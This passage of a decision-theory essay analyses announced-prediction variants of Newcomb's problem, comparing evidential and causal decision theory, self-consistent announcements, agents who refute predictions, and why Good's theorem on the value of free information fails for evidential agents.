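The formula gives the probability that the predictor, rather than the announcement, would be at fault for a mismatch. Primitive conditional probabilities left that judgment to the agent. EDT one-boxes in the first example, even though a two-boxer would have a 91% chance of finding the million, because two-boxing gives up a 9% chance of a million dollars, worth about $90,000, for an extra $1,000. The threshold for two-boxing is still about 99.9% confidence that the predictor would be at fault, and it depends only on the stakes. If the transparent box held $500,000, EDT would two-box whenever the messenger was at least as reliable as the predictor.

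A better predictor can therefore make EDT switch to one-boxing. With e at 1% and d at 0.001%, EDT two-boxes because two-boxing is worth $11 more, as the table shows. If e falls to 0.1% and d stays the same, the probability of a full box given two-boxing and "you will one-box" falls to about 99%. Two-boxing is then worth about $991,000, and EDT one-boxes. Improving the messenger instead favors two-boxing, and improving both in proportion leaves the verdict roughly unchanged.

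This makes one-boxing the more natural conclusion when the predictor is very good and the agent hears the forecast by word of mouth. If the predictor errs once in a million cases, EDT two-boxes only if the messenger errs less than once in a billion, and it is hard to see how a spoken sentence could be that reliable. But an agent seldom has reason to trust a predictor that much. Suppose it knows only that the predictor has been right 24 times out of 24. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a chance from a short record, puts the probability of an error next time at 1 in 26. EDT would then two-box only if the messenger's error rate were below about 1 in 25,000. That is still demanding, though careful written instructions or several independent witnesses might achieve it.

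The calculation also assumes that the messenger is reporting the prediction. Suppose the speaker is instead a time traveller who watched the agent choose and who occasionally misremembers. The traveller's report is then connected to the prediction only through the act. If the agent supposes that it two-boxes after hearing "you will one-box", it should infer that the traveller was wrong, but this is no evidence about whether the predictor was wrong. The probability of a full box given two-boxing is still e. With e at 1%, two-boxing is worth $11,000 and one-boxing $990,000, the same as if the agent had heard nothing. An EDT agent therefore one-boxes however reliable the traveller is, provided the agent has some doubt about the report and the traveller's errors are independent of the predictor's.

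### Exact certainty as a limit

In the original announced version, e and d are both zero, so the formula for the probability of a full box given two-boxing and "you will one-box" gives 0/0. If e and d instead start as small positive numbers and shrink toward zero, the result depends on how they shrink.

Suppose the agent trusts the messenger completely, so d is zero, and e falls from 1% to 0.1% and on towards zero. The formula gives e / e = 1 at every step, so two-boxing after "you will one-box" is worth $1,001,000 and EDT two-boxes. Suppose the agent trusts the predictor completely, so e is zero, and d shrinks towards zero. The formula gives 0 / d = 0 at every step, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 and EDT one-boxes. Both sequences approach the same state of complete certainty, but EDT recommends opposite acts along them.

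The probability can also approach any value in between. If d = ke, where k is a fixed ratio, then as e shrinks the probability approaches:

1 / (1 + k)

When k is 1, the agent doubts both equally, the probability is one half, and EDT one-boxes. When k is 1/10,000, the probability approaches 0.9999 and EDT two-boxes. Knowing only that the agent is almost certain of both the announcement and the predictor is therefore not enough to determine what EDT recommends, however close to certainty the agent is.

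One might argue that one of these limits is the natural one, because philosophers who discuss reliable predictors usually allow for a mistake by the predictor and take the agent's other evidence for granted, which favours two-boxing. This is sensible when the other evidence is what the agent sees, since people generally see a pile of money more reliably than anyone forecasts a decision. It is less obviously sensible in the announced version, which stipulates a perfect predictor and a truthful announcement equally firmly. An agent needs a reason to give up one stipulation before the other, and the description of the case doesn't provide one.

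### Visible money

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see whether the second box contains the million. It therefore learns the prediction directly rather than from a messenger, and d is zero. For any e above zero, two-boxing is then worth $1,000 more than one-boxing: $1,001,000 against $1,000,000 if the second box is full, and $1,000 against nothing if it is empty. EDT two-boxes either way, although it one-boxes when the second box is opaque.

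Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, an entry in an online reference work, describes a predictor called Omega that has been right about 99% of the time. Omega fills the second box if and only if it predicts that the agent will one-box on seeing it full. An agent that sees an empty box and leaves the $1,000 behind hasn't proved Omega wrong, because the prediction was about what it would do on seeing a full box, which hasn't been tested. The entry also stipulates that Omega could be wrong next time, so that an agent facing a full box doesn't have to condition on an impossible event when it considers taking both.

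The entry explains EDT's verdict by saying that an agent looking at a full box would conclude that Omega had made its first mistake, not that its own eyes were deceiving it. The entry has the agent imagine being told that it one-boxes, but only two-boxing would suggest a mistake. For eyesight, too, d is slightly above zero. If the agent thought Omega erred only once in a million cases, EDT would recommend taking both boxes only if the agent put the chance that its eyes were wrong below one in a billion. With a 99% predictor, that chance would have to be below about one in 99,000, a standard that ordinary eyesight in good light presumably meets.

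In an older variant, the evidence is even harder to doubt. Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, imagine that the subject takes the contents of the opaque box and learns what they are before deciding whether to take the $1,000 as well. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, quotes the passage as a discussion of the transparent problem. The subject already knows whether it has the million when it makes the decision that the predictor had to forecast, so neither choice gives it further evidence about what was in the box. EDT then compares the same sum with and without an extra $1,000, and so takes the $1,000. The forum story *Rational Agents Win* uses the same order of events. Its character Irene puts the million in her bag and starts to leave, while her companion Rachel points out that Omega can no longer take it back and that $1,000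 is still in the other box. Irene leaves the $1,000 there because she had committed herself to one-boxing beforehand, which EDT's calculation at that point does not take into account.

Greene also adapts James Joyce's version of Newcomb's problem, in which a rich psychologist stops a person on her way to the bank and offers her a thousand-dollar bill. He deposited $1,000,000 in her account the previous Friday if he expected her to refuse the bill, and nothing if he expected her to accept it. In Greene's transparent version, before people decide, the psychologist tells them whether he has made the deposit. Greene treats being told as equivalent to seeing into the boxes, where EDT takes the extra thousand. For an evidentialist, this equivalence holds only if the psychologist's word is about a thousand times as reliable as his forecasts. If his forecasts are wrong 1% of the time and his statements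 about deposits 0.1% of the time, EDT advises her to refuse the bill, with the values in the second row of the table. Checking her balance could change this advice, since a bank statement is much harder to doubt than a stranger's word.

### Why the act stops being news

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, explain EDT's change of verdict with a graph of which variables depend on which. Besides the act, the prediction and the payoff, the graph includes the agent's decision rule, which determines how the agent responds to what it observes. The act depends on this rule, and so does the prediction, because the predictor forecasts well only by tracking how the agent decides. The payoff depends on both the act and the prediction.

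In their notation, V(act) is:

E[U | D = d, Obs = obs]

In this formula, U is the payoff, D is the decision, Obs is the agent's observations, and d is a particular act, not the misreport rate. CDT uses the same expression but replaces conditioning on the act with an intervention, written do(D = d). The intervention cuts the link between the act and the decision rule, so for CDT the act carries no information about the prediction.

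In the ordinary problem, the agent has observed nothing about the prediction, so its act is linked to the payoff in two ways. Two-boxing directly adds $1,000. The act is also evidence about the agent's decision rule, and therefore about the prediction, which determines whether the $1 million is there. Statisticians call this indirect link a backdoor path. EDT one-boxes because the indirect link is worth far more than $1,000.

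In the transparent version, the agent can see the money and so knows the prediction, and EDT conditions on it. The act may still be evidence about the agent's decision rule, but that evidence now gives the agent no information about the money. With the indirect path blocked, only the direct link remains, so EDT takes the extra $1,000. Of the six decision theories that MacDermott and colleagues compare, only EDT and a variant of functional decision theory (a rival to both EDT and CDT) switch from one box to two when the contents become visible.

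The same kind of graph shows why an announcement differs from visible money. The announcement depends on the prediction, but it is on a side branch, off the path from the decision rule to the payoff. If the announcement might be wrong, observing it changes the probability of each prediction without settling which one was made. The path stays open, and the act is still some evidence about the contents. With e at 1% and d at 0.1%, after "you will one-box" the probability of a full box is about 99.999% if the agent one-boxes and 91% if it two-boxes. That difference is worth about $90,000, which outweighs the $1,000. With d at 0.0001%, the difference is worth only about $99, which does not. If d is zero, the announcement fully reveals the prediction, so observing it blocks the path just as seeing the money does.

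An agent might also use the visible prediction as evidence about things other than money. Arbital suggests that it could resolve to one-box at the end of the day if and only if the S&P 500 stock index has risen. A full box would then be a sign that Omega expects the index to rise, and the agent could buy call options, which pay off if it does. This information might be worth more than the million in the box. However, an agent following EDT would have trouble carrying out the plan, because once the index had risen, two-boxing would pay $1,000 more and EDT would recommend it. Omega could foresee this, so unless something bound the agent to the plan, the contents of the box would carry no information about the index.

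For the same reason, an agent following EDT will seldom see a full box at all. Omega fills the box only when it predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000, and it is right 99% of the time about an agent that would take it. The agent's expected winnings in the transparent version are:

0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

MacDermott and colleagues give the same figure for EDT and CDT. They compare it with the expected winnings of an agent that has bound itself in advance to one-box if it sees the million, while remaining free to take the $1,000 if the second box is empty:

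0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

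## Which announcements a perfect predictor could truthfully make

So far, we have calculated what the agent should do after hearing a given announcement. Before a perfect predictor fills the box or speaks, it has to find an announcement that will still be true after the agent hears it and chooses. Depending on the agent, there may be one such announcement, two or none.

### Four response policies

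A response policy specifies what the agent does after each possible announcement. With two announcements and two acts, there are four policies. An announcement can be true only if the agent would respond to it by doing what it describes. For example, "you will one-box" can be true only if the agent would one-box after hearing it. An announcement that meets this condition is self-consistent (in mathematical terms, a fixed point of the policy). The predictor can test for this in advance. It chooses a self-consistent announcement, fills the opaque box or leaves it empty to match, and then speaks.

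| Response policy | After "you will one-box" | After "you will two-box" | Announcements that could be true | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | One-boxes | One-boxes | "You will one-box" | $1,000,000 |
| Always two-box | Two-boxes | Two-boxes | "You will two-box" | $1,000 |
| Do as told | One-boxes | Two-boxes | Either | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| Do the opposite | Two-boxes | One-boxes | Neither | None, because the case can't arise |

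If an agent ignores the announcement, the predictor can truthfully announce only the choice the agent would make anyway. If the agent always does as it is told, either announcement would be true. The predictor could toss a coin to decide what to announce and still have a perfect record, and the agent would win $500,500 on average. An agent that always does the opposite would take $1,001,000 after "you will one-box" and nothing after "you will two-box", but both announcements would be false, so a perfect predictor could make neither.

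Suppose the predictor starts with a guess, works out how the agent would respond to hearing it, and corrects the guess to match. If the agent always two-boxes, the predictor reaches "you will two-box" after at most one correction. If the agent does whatever it is told, the first guess needs no correction. If the agent does the opposite of what it is told, each corrected guess is also wrong, so the predictor never finishes.

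### Where evidential decision theory falls in the table

EDT's policy depends on how the agent evaluates the act that the announcement rules out. If the agent thinks only the predictor could have erred, it always two-boxes, so the predictor can truthfully announce only "you will two-box", and the agent gets $1,000. A CDT agent also always two-boxes, so it hears the same announcement and gets the same amount. If the EDT agent thinks only the messenger could have erred, it always one-boxes, hears "you will one-box" and gets $1,000,000. If it compares only acts with defined values, it does whatever the announcement says it will do, so either announcement would be true and its payoff depends on which one the predictor picks.

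Oddly, the agent's winnings can differ by $999,000 depending on which of two errors it considers less likely, although neither error ever happens.

With primitive conditional probabilities, EDT can also choose the opposite of what was announced. Suppose the agent would blame any mismatch between the announcement and its choice on whichever error would mean the million is in the box. If it two-boxed after "you will one-box", it would blame the predictor, so two-boxing is worth $1,001,000 and one-boxing $1,000,000. If it one-boxed after "you will two-box", it would blame the announcement, so one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000. These hopeful beliefs lead the agent to contradict either announcement, even though it has no wish to be contrary, so a perfect predictor can't truthfully announce the agent's choice.

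Small error rates can have the same effect if the messenger is better at reporting one forecast than the other. Suppose the predictor errs 1% of the time, and the messenger misreports a "two-box" forecast once in a million cases and a "one-box" forecast once in a thousand. After "you will one-box", two-boxing is worth about $1,000,900 and one-boxing about $1,000,000. After "you will two-box", one-boxing is worth about $90,000 and two-boxing about $1,010. EDT therefore recommends doing the opposite of whatever the messenger announces. But these estimates can't be right for an agent that follows the recommendation, because the predictor would be wrong about it whenever the messenger was accurate, so an agent that understood its own policy would have to revise them.

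An EDT agent can two-box after a perfect predictor has told it "you will two-box", and it will do so if it trusts the messenger more than the predictor. The predictor can't truthfully tell an agent "you will one-box" if the agent would respond by two-boxing, because that response would make the announcement false.

A perfect predictor never says "you will one-box" to an agent who would respond by taking both boxes, though a fallible one would sometimes do so by mistake. The announcement doesn't restrain the agent, but an agent who always two-boxes never hears it from a perfect predictor, so EDT's calculation for that announcement describes a situation this agent never faces. The agent's disposition still matters, because it rules out the only announcement that comes with a million dollars.

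### Subjects who set out to refute a prediction

Philosophers discussed the do-the-opposite agent before Nozick published Newcomb's problem. They were asking about determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. If determinism is true, it seems that someone who knew enough could predict any person's next act. But a person who hears the prediction can try to falsify it. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) describes a case in which researchers ask a prediction machine what Bob, a habitual rebel, will do if they show him its prediction. Either the machine gets Bob wrong, although it may have all the information it needs, or Bob doesn't rebel, although he seems free to.

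The puzzle doesn't depend on free will. Oldenquist (1967), in *Self-Prediction*, describes a simple machine that can do x or y. It reads a prediction from a punched card and does the opposite, so no card is ever right. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, uses a box that has a red light and a green light and flashes whichever colour wasn't predicted. As she points out, a computer program that did this would be easy to write and would be deterministic.

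Such a machine is also easy to predict, as long as the prediction isn't fed into it. Someone who knows the wiring and sees which card is going in can tell exactly what the machine will do. Oldenquist compares an operator who inserts the "x" card while expecting y to someone who tells a person that he will make one decision, knowing that hearing this will cause him to make the other.

A do-the-opposite agent limits what a perfect predictor can truthfully announce, but the predictor can still forecast the agent's choice in secret. It could forecast one-boxing, put the million in the box and say "you will two-box". The agent would then one-box, so the forecast would be correct and only the announcement would be false. If the predictor said nothing, the agent would face the ordinary problem, and the predictor could forecast its choice as it would anyone else's.

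The best-known story in this debate comes from Alvin Goldman's *Actions, predictions, and books of life* (1968), and is reprinted in Futility Closet's *Future Perfect* (2012). Goldman imagines finding a library book that correctly describes his whole life, minute by minute. He tries to refute it by looking up an entry 18 minutes ahead, which is "He is reading this sentence", and closing the book so that he won't be reading it then. He gets lost in an earlier chapter, and when he remembers his plan it is already 3:21. He thinks the entry was for 3:19, so he believes he has won. He looks it up to check and finds that it was for 3:21, so he is reading the sentence at the predicted time.

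Goldman's character wants to do the opposite of what he reads, but he ends up doing what he read. A response policy covers what an agent would actually do, including its mistakes, so a predictor could make a true announcement even to someone determined to refute it, if it could find one that the person would fail to refute. It could not find one for someone who always succeeded. Broadview Press' *Free Will* (2011), a textbook page based on Goldman's example, replaces his character with Fred Schmidlap, who reads each prediction about his socks and reliably makes it false. No book that shows Fred these predictions can be correct, though a psychologist could still predict his choice of socks correctly and keep the prediction secret.

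Ismael argues that if a supposedly perfect predictor had to announce its forecast to an agent built to refute it, either the forecast would be inaccurate or the agent would malfunction. She compares this to stories in which a time traveller sets out to kill his grandfather and slips on a banana peel. One slip is believable, but a perfect predictor that announced its forecasts to many such agents would need a slip every time.

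### Whether secrecy is enough

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argues that keeping a prediction secret doesn't always protect it. He calls a person "contrapredictive" if proving the predictor wrong is worth more to him than the differences between his options. When the prediction in Newcomb's problem is announced, a causal decision theorist only has to value proving the predictor wrong at more than $1,000 to do the opposite of either announcement. After "you will one-box", they take both boxes anyway. After "you will two-box", they know the opaque box is empty, so taking only that box costs them $1,000.

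Scriven then supposes that the contrapredictive person knows all the information the predictor is using and can work out what follows from it before choosing. If that information implied that he would perform some act, he would discover this and do something else, making the implication false. The information must therefore imply a false prediction or none at all, even if the predictor announces nothing. Scriven distinguishes these "unmakable" predictions from secret ones, which "are still predictions."

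In Newcomb's problem, an agent with these abilities wouldn't need an announcement, because it could derive the prediction itself. A predictor can therefore secretly predict the choice of a do-the-opposite agent only if the predictor knows something the agent doesn't or can calculate something the agent can't. The ordinary story seems to assume this, since the agent isn't supposed to know the forecast. Ismael notes that Scriven's version also raises the question of who finishes calculating first. Speed doesn't matter if the predictor has to reveal its answer, because the agent can wait for it.

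An obvious reply to Scriven is that the contrapredictive person is predictable, since he will do the opposite of what the predictor expects. Scriven answers that this is nearly uninformative if the person has many options, because it rules out only one of them. The reply is much stronger in Newcomb's problem, where the agent has only two options. An onlooker who hears "you will one-box" and knows the agent's policy can be sure that the agent will take both boxes. Scriven observes that a person can falsify at most one fewer predictor than he has options, so an agent with two options can falsify only one. But if the agent also heard the onlooker's prediction and cared more about refuting that one, it would falsify the onlooker's prediction instead.

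Scriven illustrates the ability to rebel with an experiment. Somebody guesses whether he will turn his head left or right and tells him the guess, and he turns the other way. An all-knowing predictor might have predicted the other direction, but each guess had an even chance of matching its prediction. The chance that no guess matched is one in four after two rounds and less than one in a thousand after ten. This is fairly good evidence that Scriven can do the opposite of whatever somebody announces, which he admits is a fairly trivial feat.

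Scriven reports that Donald MacKay, another participant in the debate, emphasised that a person can't believe a prediction of his own choice, whoever makes it. This may be true of a do-the-opposite agent that acts on what it believes, but it seems too strong as a general claim. An agent that always two-boxes can believe "you will two-box" without affecting the outcome. A do-as-told agent can also believe the prediction it is given, because believing it leads the agent to make the predicted choice.

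Oldenquist describes a related problem for agents that try to predict their own decisions from causes. To know that certain causes will lead it to a decision, the agent has to know that its prediction won't change that decision. Its conclusion about this is a new fact about its state of mind, which might also affect the decision, so it has to check that too, and so on without end. A predictor outside the agent can avoid this regress. In the announced version, it only needs to know how the agent would respond to each of the two possible announcements.

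Ismael also questions whether determinism would make a perfect predictor possible. She argues that the laws yield a definite future only from the total state of the universe, which no one inside it can know in advance. Something outside the events a person could know about could always intervene. If she is right, determinism doesn't guarantee the perfect predictor in Newcomb's problem, and we have to stipulate it. The table of response policies would stay the same, since it depends only on the announcement being true and the agent responding to it.

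### Perfect prediction as a consistency requirement

Ghislain Fourny argues in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* that forecasting people differs from forecasting the weather because people who learn of a forecast can change their behaviour and make it false. A perfect predictor therefore has to allow for the effect of its own prediction, which makes perfect prediction a fixed-point problem. In the announced version, the predictor has to find an announcement that will still be true after the agent hears it. There may be no such announcement, as when the agent always does the opposite of what it is told it will do.

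What a predictor is allowed to announce can affect whether any announcement would still be true after the agent hears it. Scriven discusses a result by the economist Herbert Simon, who showed that a pollster can sometimes publish the exact percentage of people who will vote a certain way after reading the forecast. Scriven objects that this can fail if the voters' response jumps, for instance if a candidate's supporters desert him the moment a poll shows him ahead.

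The same mathematics applies to a single agent that hears "you will one-box with probability p". If its actual probability of one-boxing changes without jumps as p changes, at least one value of p must be self-consistent. Scriven suggests that a contrary person could respond to a forecast of r% by acting that way (100 − r)% of the time, but a forecast of 50% would then come true. To refute every forecast, the agent needs a jump. It could one-box for certain if p is 50% or less, and two-box for certain if p is higher. (Under Nozick's extra rule, an agent that really did leave its choice to chance would find the box empty.)

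Arbital points out a similar restriction when both boxes are transparent. Omega can't follow a rule to fill the second box if and only if the agent will in fact one-box, because some agent might two-box on seeing a full box and one-box on seeing an empty one. Arbital's own rule therefore depends only on what the agent would do on seeing a full box. In the announced version, the predictor could likewise truthfully tell a do-the-opposite agent, "If I had said that you would one-box, you would have two-boxed," because this describes the agent's policy without predicting what the agent will do next.

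If two announcements are self-consistent, the predictor can make either one truthfully. Ismael describes a similar case, in which somebody asks an oracle whether the answer it is about to display is "yes". Either answer would be true, so the oracle is free to choose the one whose effects it prefers. A predictor facing a do-as-told agent has the same freedom, so its announcement is closer to a decision than to a forecast. It could say "you will one-box" if it wanted the agent to be rich, or "you will two-box" if it wanted to keep its million.

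Fourny also considers consistency as a rule for the agent. He cites the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy's maxim against acting in a way that would have been impossible if others had anticipated it. Two-boxing after "you will one-box" breaks this rule, because a predictor that anticipated it would not have made that announcement. One-boxing after "you will two-box" breaks it for the same reason. An agent that follows the maxim therefore does what the predictor announced. The maxim gives it a reason for its choice, which an EDT agent lacks when it one-boxes because two-boxing has no defined value, but neither agent considers the money.

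## Why the agent would pay not to be told

Suppose the predictor lets the agent choose whether to hear the announcement. The agent follows EDT and trusts the messenger far more than the predictor, so it would two-box after either announcement, and it knows this. The predictor takes the offer into account and forecasts the agent's final choice of boxes, whether or not the agent listens.

### The price of silence

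If the agent declines to listen, it faces the ordinary problem, one-boxes and expects $1,000,000. If it listens, it will two-box whatever it hears. A perfect predictor foresees this, leaves the opaque box empty and announces "you will two-box", so the agent expects $1,000. The value of information is the expected value of choosing after learning something, minus that of choosing without learning it. For this agent, the value of the announcement is:

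V(listen) − V(don't listen) = $1,000 − $1,000,000 = −$999,000

It would therefore pay any sum below $999,000 for silence.

If the predictor errs 1% of the time, the agent expects $990,000 if it is not told and $11,000 if it is, so it would pay up to $979,000 not to be told. In general, for an error rate e, it would pay up to $999,000 − $2,000,000e. This is also the amount by which one-boxing beats two-boxing in the ordinary problem, because the only effect of being told is that the agent two-boxes instead of one-boxing.

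The most the agent would pay not to hear the forecast drops abruptly to zero as the messenger becomes less reliable. If the predictor errs 1% of the time and the messenger misreports one forecast in a million, the agent two-boxes after either announcement and would pay up to $979,000 not to hear it. If the messenger instead misreports one forecast in a thousand, the agent one-boxes after either announcement, so it loses nothing by listening and would much rather hear this messenger than the more accurate one.

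An agent that always one-boxes would pay nothing to avoid the announcement, and the same is true of a CDT agent, which two-boxes whether or not it hears one. The most a do-as-told agent would pay depends on what it expects to hear. If it thinks the predictor will toss a coin to decide what to announce, the expected value of listening is $500,500, and it would pay up to $499,500 to avoid listening.

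Suppose the agent pays $900,000 not to be told, after the box has already been filled or left empty. If the box is full, the agent ends up with $100,000, but it would have had $1,001,000 if it had listened and taken both boxes. If the box is empty, it loses $900,000, but it would have gained $1,000. Either way, it is $901,000 worse off than if it had listened and two-boxed, so a causal theorist would call the payment a waste. The evidentialist can answer that, with a perfect predictor, agents that pay leave with $100,000 and agents that listen leave with $1,000. This is the same disagreement as in the original Newcomb's problem, but with more at stake than the $1,000 in the transparent box.

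Under CDT, whether the agent should pay depends on when the offer comes. If it comes before the predictor fills the box, declining to listen affects what the predictor will put there. An adviser who accepted CDT and knew that the agent would follow EDT afterwards would therefore tell it to pay. Under EDT, the agent should pay whether the offer comes before or after the box is filled.

### The naive agent's mistake

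A less careful agent might instead want to be told its choice. It currently intends to one-box, so it expects to hear "you will one-box". It would then know that the million was there, take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000. On this reasoning, it would pay up to $1,000 to hear the announcement.

With a perfect predictor, this plan can't succeed, because an agent that would two-box after hearing "you will one-box" never hears it. With a predictor that errs 1% of the time, the naive agent calculates:

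0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000

The 99% is the chance that an agent hears "you will one-box" if it goes on to one-box. This agent plans to two-box, so its chance of hearing this is 1%, and its correct expected payoff is $11,000.

In the announced version, the predictor forecasts the choice that the agent actually makes. The naive calculation would be right if the predictor had instead forecast only what the agent would do uninformed, and somebody else had then surprised the agent by showing it the forecast. In that case, the agent could expect $991,000.

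To avoid the mistake, the agent should first work out what it would do at the last stage and then use that to evaluate the earlier choice. In *The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism*, Dziurosz-Serafinowicz (2023) calls this approach sophisticated choice and describes it as the usual way to analyse sequential decisions. A sophisticated EDT agent knows it won't be able to keep its present intention once it has heard the announcement, so it declines to listen.

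### Good's theorem

Most decision theorists would find it odd to pay to avoid free, true information. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that an expected-utility maximizer never lowers its expected utility by accepting such information before it chooses. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms reports that Leonard Savage had proved a form of the theorem in 1954, and that Frank Ramsey had sketched one in two manuscript pages in the 1920s.

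Neth illustrates the theorem in *Rational Aversion to Information* with a race between two horses, A and B. A bet on either horse wins $1 if that horse wins and loses $2 otherwise. The agent thinks the horses are equally likely to win, so each bet has an expected value of −$0.50 and it does best not to bet. But it can first listen to an accurate weather forecast. Horse A has a 3/4 chance of winning in the rain, horse B has a 3/4 chance in sunshine, and rain and sunshine are equally likely. After either forecast, a bet on the favoured horse is worth 3/4 × $1 − 1/4 × $2 = $0.25, so listening raises the agent's expected winnings from $0 to $0.25.

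The proof needs only a few lines. Let m be a message the agent might receive, and let E(A | m) be the expected utility of act A once the agent has received m. Then:

Value of choosing now = max over A of [ Σ P(m) × E(A | m) ]

Value of choosing after the message = Σ P(m) × [ max over A of E(A | m) ]

Both sums run over the possible messages. Let A* be the act the agent would choose now. Whatever message arrives, A* is still available, so the best act after that message is at least as good as A*. Multiplying by P(m) and summing over the messages preserves this inequality, so the second value can't be lower than the first. It is strictly higher unless a single act is best after every message.

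Skyrms sets out several assumptions behind this argument. Getting the information must not change the facts that matter to the decision. This assumption fails in a film where Lou Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure, which uses it up. The agent must also be certain that it will update its beliefs correctly and then choose the best act. A prisoner who expects a worm in his brain to make him believe the opposite of whatever he learns has good reason to avoid learning anything. Neth argues that people should never be certain that they will update correctly, and that this uncertainty can make it rational to turn down free information.

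The EDT agent declines the announcement because it is sure that it will update correctly and then follow EDT. None of the above explains its refusal, since the announcement doesn't change the contents of the box and the agent has no doubts about its future reasoning. The refusal conflicts with another assumption of the proof, that the states are probabilistically independent of the acts.

### The step that fails

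In Good's proof, each message has a single weight, P(m), whichever act the agent is considering. EDT evaluates an act by conditioning on it, and that includes the probability of each message:

V(A) = Σ P(m | A) × V(A | m)

The table below gives these sums for a predictor that errs 1% of the time and a messenger whose errors are rare enough to ignore.

| | Contribution of "you will one-box" | Contribution of "you will two-box" | V(act) |
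|---|---|---|---|
| **One-box** | 0.99 × $1,000,000 | 0.01 × $0 | $990,000 |
| **Two-box** | 0.01 × $1,001,000 | 0.99 × $1,000 | $11,000 |

After each message, two-boxing pays $1,000 more, so the part of the proof that compares acts after a given message is sound. If both rows used the same weights, two-boxing would also be worth $1,000 more overall. With 0.99 and 0.01 in both rows, the totals would be $990,000 and $991,000, which is the naive agent's comparison. But in EDT, the weights depend on the act. Switching to two-boxing gains $1,000 after each message but moves 98% of the probability from the message that accompanies a full box to the one that accompanies an empty box.

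Good's theorem also implies that an act that is best after every possible message was already best before the message came. The EDT agent violates this, because it would two-box after either announcement but one-boxes if it hears nothing. This is why the friend who has seen inside the opaque box can't persuade an evidentialist. The agent knows she would advise two-boxing whatever she saw, but it doesn't accept that it should therefore follow that advice without hearing it.

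Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, argue that Good's theorem is not a platitude and may be false. They think the correct advice is to make one's act depend on the answer to a question, and that looking before one leaps is rational only as a way of doing this. The person at the racetrack meets this condition because she backs different horses in different weather. The EDT agent doesn't, because it takes both boxes whatever the announcement is. It therefore has no reason to listen, but explaining the $999,000 also requires EDT's claim that an agent's own two-boxing is evidence of an empty box.

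*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* includes a case, "Newcomb Revelation", in which the predictor has taken into account that the agent will be offered a look inside the opaque box, and EDT says to decline. The case counts against the theorem only if one accepts EDT. The article points out that EDT can be put in Savage's framework, which Good used, with a restriction on what counts as a state, so one can't protect the theorem by saying that EDT has no place there. If states have to be independent of acts, for example, "the box is full" can't be a state, although "the predictor is right" can. What the agent learns then depends on its act as well as on the state. Good's proof doesn't apply to this case because it treats a message as information about the state alone.

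### When the theorem holds for each theory

Skyrms credits Ernest Adams and Roger Rosenkrantz with showing, in a 1980 paper, that the theorem fails in Richard Jeffrey's version of EDT. He makes the same point with a variation on Newcomb's problem in which the experimenter offers the agent a peek under the opaque box, but warns that her predictions are just as accurate for people who get this offer. An evidentialist agent will presumably refuse, because it would take both boxes whatever it saw, and taking both would be bad news about what was under the opaque one.

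Skyrms's results are more favourable for CDT. The version of CDT that Gibbard and Harper developed from a suggestion by Robert Stalnaker can be translated into Savage's theory, so the theorem holds for it too. Skyrms's own version allows an act to have several possible consequences in the same state, and there the theorem holds under two conditions. First, the message must be free, in the sense that it doesn't change how much the agent values any outcome. Second, it must give information only about which state the agent is in, without changing the chance of each consequence given the state and the act. Skyrms thinks any proper application of the theory meets the second condition.

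Maher (1990), in *Symptomatic Acts and the Value of Evidence in Causal Decision Theory*, found an exception. Getting information can itself be a symptomatic act, meaning an act that is evidence for a state it has no tendency to cause. CDT may then recommend against a free observation if the agent knows that it will keep using CDT for its later choices.

Dziurosz-Serafinowicz gives a simplified version of Maher's example. Professor Finkelstein puts a quarter in a black box and another in a white box. The agent may bet that the quarter in the black box is lying heads up. If it wins, it gets both coins, and if it loses, it pays $1, so the bet is worth taking only if heads is more than two-thirds likely. Before betting, the agent may look in the white box. Finkelstein has predicted whether it will look, and if he predicted that it would, he left the black box's quarter heads up.

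Suppose Finkelstein is right 90% of the time, the agent starts out 50% confident of heads, and the coin in the white box is only weak evidence about the other. If the agent looks, the fact that it looked makes it about 90% confident of heads, so it will bet whatever it sees. Before it looks, CDT ignores this evidence and still gives heads a probability of 50%. It therefore values looking at:

0.5 × $0.50 − 0.5 × $1 = −$0.25

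The agent could instead leave the white box shut and not bet, which is worth nothing, so CDT recommends against looking. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz reaches the same conclusion, with a loss of about 39 cents. However, in his figures, the agent is equally likely to end up 80% or 40% confident of heads. These average 60%, which doesn't fit a predictor that is right 90% of the time. They do fit one that is right 60% of the time, but CDT then recommends looking, for an expected gain of about four cents.

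The CDT agent would avoid looking because it now disagrees with the choice it would make after looking. It expects that it would bet because of evidence it now regards as irrelevant. Looking would do no harm if the agent could commit to not betting. Maher shows that CDT never recommends against a free observation when the agent can control its future choices.

EDT makes the opposite mistake in Finkelstein's experiment, where it overvalues looking. It counts looking as evidence of heads, so it values looking and then betting at 0.9 × $0.50 − 0.1 × $1 = $0.35. None of this value comes from what the agent sees in the white box, because it bets either way. The agent would pay up to 35 cents to look even if the coin there carried no information about the other one. Asking for the announcement in Newcomb's problem is also a symptomatic act for an agent that would then two-box, but it is evidence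 of an empty box, so EDT advises against it. In both cases, EDT assigns a value to the act of getting the information, and this can outweigh the value of the information itself.

Dziurosz-Serafinowicz proposes to restore the theorem for causal theorists with a rule called principled ratificationism, which forbids an act if, supposing the agent has chosen it, some alternative has a higher causal expected value. He proves that this rule never forbids free learning, even when the learning is symptomatic. The proof is essentially Good's, with every probability conditional on the agent's having chosen to learn. In Finkelstein's experiment, an agent that supposes it has looked is 90% confident of heads, so it no longer objects to the bet it would then make.

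Two of the seven assumptions behind this result conflict with each other. One is that learning is evidence about the states, and the other is that not learning isn't. A state's overall probability is a weighted average of its probabilities given learning and given not learning, so if the agent might do either, both acts are evidence about the states or neither is. The proof still works because it compares the two options on the supposition that the agent learns, so it doesn't depend on what not learning would have indicated.

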